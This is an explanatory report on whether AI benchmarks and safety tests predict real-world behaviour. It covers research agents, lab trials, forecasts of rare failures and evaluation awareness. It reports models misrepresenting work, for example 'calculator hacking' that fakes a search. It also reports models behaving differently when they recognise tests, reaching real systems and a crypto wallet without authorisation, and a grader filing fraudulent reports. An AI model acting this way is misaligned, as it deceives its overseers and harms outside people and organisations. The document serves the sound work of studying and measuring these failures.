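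Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra partly reproduced SDPO without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but gave up after several bad results. So coming up with a good idea was only part of the difficulty.

The comparison is hard because SDPO is a human idea that worked. Many human researchers with the same computing time would also have failed to find something as good. The test covers only one human method, so the 15% could have been quite different with another.

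In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 spend six days on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had $3,000 for model usage, additional money for experiments, and full internet access. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

Opus did all the engineering without help. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Opus had suggested ideas much like the authors' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of its budget for using the model.

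Opus sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. Opus mostly responded by adding caveats, but it needed to redesign the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

The authors had worked on these questions for months, so they were much better placed than anonymous reviewers to judge the answers. However, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous review would have had other problems. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that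 are accepted.

These two studies together cover only three research questions, and models have improved since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were "improving rapidly" and becoming harder to measure. Still, the two studies suggest that success on tasks with a fixed measure overstated how well mid-2026 agents could carry out a whole project.

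### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much the models help novices with laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

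In the AI group, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the benefit of AI and how well novices would do without it.

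The AI group got further on average. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

AI helped novices much more on computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. This ratio is above the upper end of the interval from the laboratory study. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit on written tests did not carry over to laboratory work.

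Hong and colleagues think one reason is that experts write the test questions. Experts know the right terms and can often spot a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask. Many laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching someone, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The team checked whether using AI more was linked to success on only one task, and found that people who used it more were no more likely to succeed.

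The trial used models from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Newer models or more practised users could do better, so the trial doesn't show that today's models would give novices little help.

### How scientists use AI in practice

Most scientists use AI for parts of a project, and many report that it saves them a lot of time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

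These are the scientists' own estimates, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial of programmers. The survey also recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the researchers behind it work for Google, which sells AI models.

The scientists' answers about what slows them down are probably more reliable than their estimates of hours saved. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Faster work at one stage may add little to the final output, as when programmers write more code but it has to wait for review.

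Checking AI output takes up some of the time saved. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes one of the survey's lead researchers as saying that, among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Hall also contrasts a proof, which people can check against formal rules, with a prediction about what a protein does, which they have to test in a living system.

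Records of use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Relative to the time the work takes, researchers used Claude two to four times as much for the fifth of tasks that AI should be best at, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study (2026). They hardly used it for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. A language model rated what AI should be able to do, so the ratings aren't benchmark scores. The result suggests that a rough measure of ability can predict where scientists will use AI, though not how much they gain from it.

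Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that the academics asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

### When a score carries over

A good benchmark score is most likely to predict good results in practice when researchers have already stated the question precisely and can check the answer quickly and reliably. Open problems in mathematics often meet both conditions, as do many physics calculations and hurricane forecasts.

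Checks need to be reliable as well as quick. Repeating Epoch AI's final comparison with fresh training runs, which the agents could not select from, would have shown that the agents' results were inflated. Repeating experiments would not have helped with the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, because the agent also had to decide which experiments would answer the question.

Test makers face the same limits as researchers. They need questions with clear answers that they can check easily, so they mostly choose the parts of science where it is already obvious whether AI has succeeded or failed. Chandra and colleagues found it easier to collect such problems in quantum field theory than in some other areas of physics, and their test has seven problems from that field but only two from particle physics. An average score across a science therefore tends to give too little weight to the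 research that is hardest to check, which is also where the score is least likely to predict how well AI performs in practice.

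## Do safety tests predict how deployed models behave?

Harmful behaviour by a deployed model is harder to forecast than whether its code will be merged or its diagnoses will be correct. The worst harms are rare, so a test may not contain any examples. Users also adapt, and once someone posts a request that gets round a model's refusals, thousands of people can copy it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

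### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Suppose a model does something harmful in one query out of 100,000. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries contains no example is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The test therefore misses the behaviour about 90% of the time. In 100 million queries from real users, it would happen about 1,000 times.

A clean result is also weak evidence about the level of risk. If a model fails none of 10,000 queries, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million queries. The test doesn't rank models well either. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries would still show no failures 37% of the time, even though it fails ten times as often as a model that fails once in 100,000. A developer would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing the second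 model fail at least once.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of a small test. A model's answers vary, so the same query might produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. An ordinary test looks at one answer and records a pass. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour. They then look at how fast this probability rises among the riskiest queries:

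1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

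The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the top probability by the same factor.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If this continues with each tenfold increase in queries, the logarithm will be about −2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, or 1.7%. A developer with only 1,000 test queries, none of which produced a harmful answer more than once in 10,000 tries, could forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer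 about once in 60 tries.

To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were much larger, but these mostly involved tiny probabilities.

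Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries would exceed a set level of risk in cases where the test was too small to be expected to include even one. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

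They repeated the exercise with ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions with one bad option, such as increasing its own power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the test instructions had made the model favour that option.

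A developer can't use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to rank two similar models, but can use it to judge whether to expect a handful of failures or many thousands. The evidence for such forecasts is limited because the "deployments" were sets of test queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask, and their largest deployments were far smaller than real ones, which can handle billions of queries a day. Their method therefore helps predict rare failures, but does not account for users who adapt or models that recognise tests.

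### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the team graded live conversations with the new model the same way.

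The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live rates, but made those for earlier models in hindsight.

The replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where its live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right in 7 of the 13, about as often as a coin flip would be. These results give no evidence that the usual test can predict which problems will get worse, though 13 cases are too few to rule it out.

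The forecast rates correlated at 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly, so the high correlation is only weak evidence of accuracy. A harder test is to compare the forecast with the assumption that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. The table shows how often the replay gave a more accurate rate for GPT-5.4 than that assumption did.

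| Replay compared with | All categories | Categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's difficult prompts | Better in 6 of 9 | Better in 4 of 4 |
| Assuming no change | Better in 11 of 20 | Better in 8 of 11 |

Overall, the replay's predictions were not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.66), partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The replay did better in categories where behaviour changed a lot. Developers most need forecasts for those categories, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

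The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the test set-up and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. It suspects that the replay generated replies through different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this.

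Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A rarer failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

The main study also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and coding agents. Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The team therefore had a second model imitate the results of the agent's actions, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model had to identify the real session in a pair, it picked the imitation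 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model, because GPT-5.4 produced both the original and the replayed sessions.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. An outside auditor could use WildChat for a rough check, but not to choose between two similar models.

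Some failures will still be discovered only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find them by having a reasoning model study how users respond to an AI's reply.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could make a safety test misleading even with unlimited queries. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test, and searched that reasoning for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how people oversee or grade it. Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, and reward-hacking tests check whether it gets a good grade without properly doing the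 task.

| | Live use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

Replayed conversations look like real use to the model because they are mostly taken from real use. Models can easily spot the usual tests, often from their format, such as exam-style questions. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice it unprompted, and a model that does notice may not act on it.

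Safety tests can greatly underestimate misbehaviour if models often recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it sees no sign of a test, but never when it recognises one. If it recognises 26.8% of tests, the share where GPT-5.2 mentioned a safety test in its reasoning, the measured rate is 7.3%, which is a modest error. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, a hundred times too low. The written reasoning doesn't show which figure is closer, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

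There is good evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, but no reliable general estimate of how much. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues found that it affected the decisions of the model they studied more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026), METR raised the concern that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and noted misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. According to a forum post by Ivanov, the testing group Apollo Research cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly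 assess the same model.

Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model's test results would be more trustworthy if this drop means it recognises fewer tests, but it may recognise just as many and write about them less.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet.

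### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score may also measure how capable a model is rather than how safe it is. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so models that were better at mathematics and general knowledge also tended to get better safety scores. For instance, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods partly measures its factual knowledge. A developer could then report progress on safety each time it trained a larger model, even if the model behaved no differently toward users.

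This matters because later evidence suggests that more capable models often don't behave better in use. On Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark, more capable models tended to handle conflict worse. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 misbehaviours in live ChatGPT use, and the rates of 9 of them changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A higher score on a benchmark that tracks capability would have been a poor reason to expect improvement in those 9.

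Tests of dangerous knowledge, which are meant to measure capability, can overstate the danger. In the wet-lab trial, novices gained much less from AI than written biology tests suggested.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June. In one, an unreleased model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning had included doubts about whether the action was acceptable.

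These cases can't show how well safety tests predict behaviour, because nobody has published how many sessions they came from. Several happened during training or testing, not while customers were using the models. The number of known cases also depends on what companies find and choose to publish. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it disclosed in October two or three months after they happened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it also left out an episode in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, because it considered this similar to cases it had already shared. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosure.

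Comparing companies by their published incidents would be just as misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, 24 of them from public documents. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is better evidence of how much it had written about its models' failures than of how often those models fail.

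Anthropic's incidents show how much a failure rate depends on which situations are counted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The other two rows come from Anthropic's searches for unauthorised access.

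| Records examined | Incidents | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of the UK exercise | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| 141,000 records of security tests where Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 481 million records, including many unrelated to security | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The rows cover different models and somewhat different behaviour, so they are only loosely comparable. The third rate is low mainly because most of the 481 million records gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. A useful forecast would need the failure rate in each kind of situation and how often users will create that situation. Anthropic's first search missed records that included the fourth incident, so its initial count of failures was too low.

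The laboratories have responded partly by changing their systems. OpenAI told Forlini's readers on its disclosure page that it had strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. It also improved its automated grading. In the hospital data case, a grading model had failed to flag the behaviour consistently, and on 6 October another grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that such graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make cheating more common. Williams and colleagues also used automated grading to measure misbehaviour, so any misbehaviour the grader missed could lower both the forecast and the live rate, making them agree even though both were too low.

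OpenAI also paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which would link higher scores to better outcomes. But OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards at around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the tests predicted.

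Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards. Its testing had therefore identified the right kinds of behaviour, but this falls far short of predicting how often they would occur or how serious they would be.

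### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessment

No catastrophe has happened, so forecasts of the most serious harms can't be checked against a rate observed in deployment. A developer has to argue from other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining threats. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

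Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

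That reason matters for anyone who treats the lack of catastrophes as evidence that alignment tests work. Roughly speaking:

risk = chance the model attempts serious harm × chance it is able to succeed × chance safeguards fail

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding if it attempts something harmful. The total risk is then at most 1 in 10,000, even if the model is certain to try and there are no safeguards. An alignment test could be completely wrong about how likely the model is to try, and nothing would go visibly wrong. If a later model has a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding, the same mistake could be disastrous. Past safety is therefore weak evidence that the tests will be accurate for more capable models.

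The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was fairly light. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. In March, METR had similarly judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible.

METR had much more access for a November review of a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
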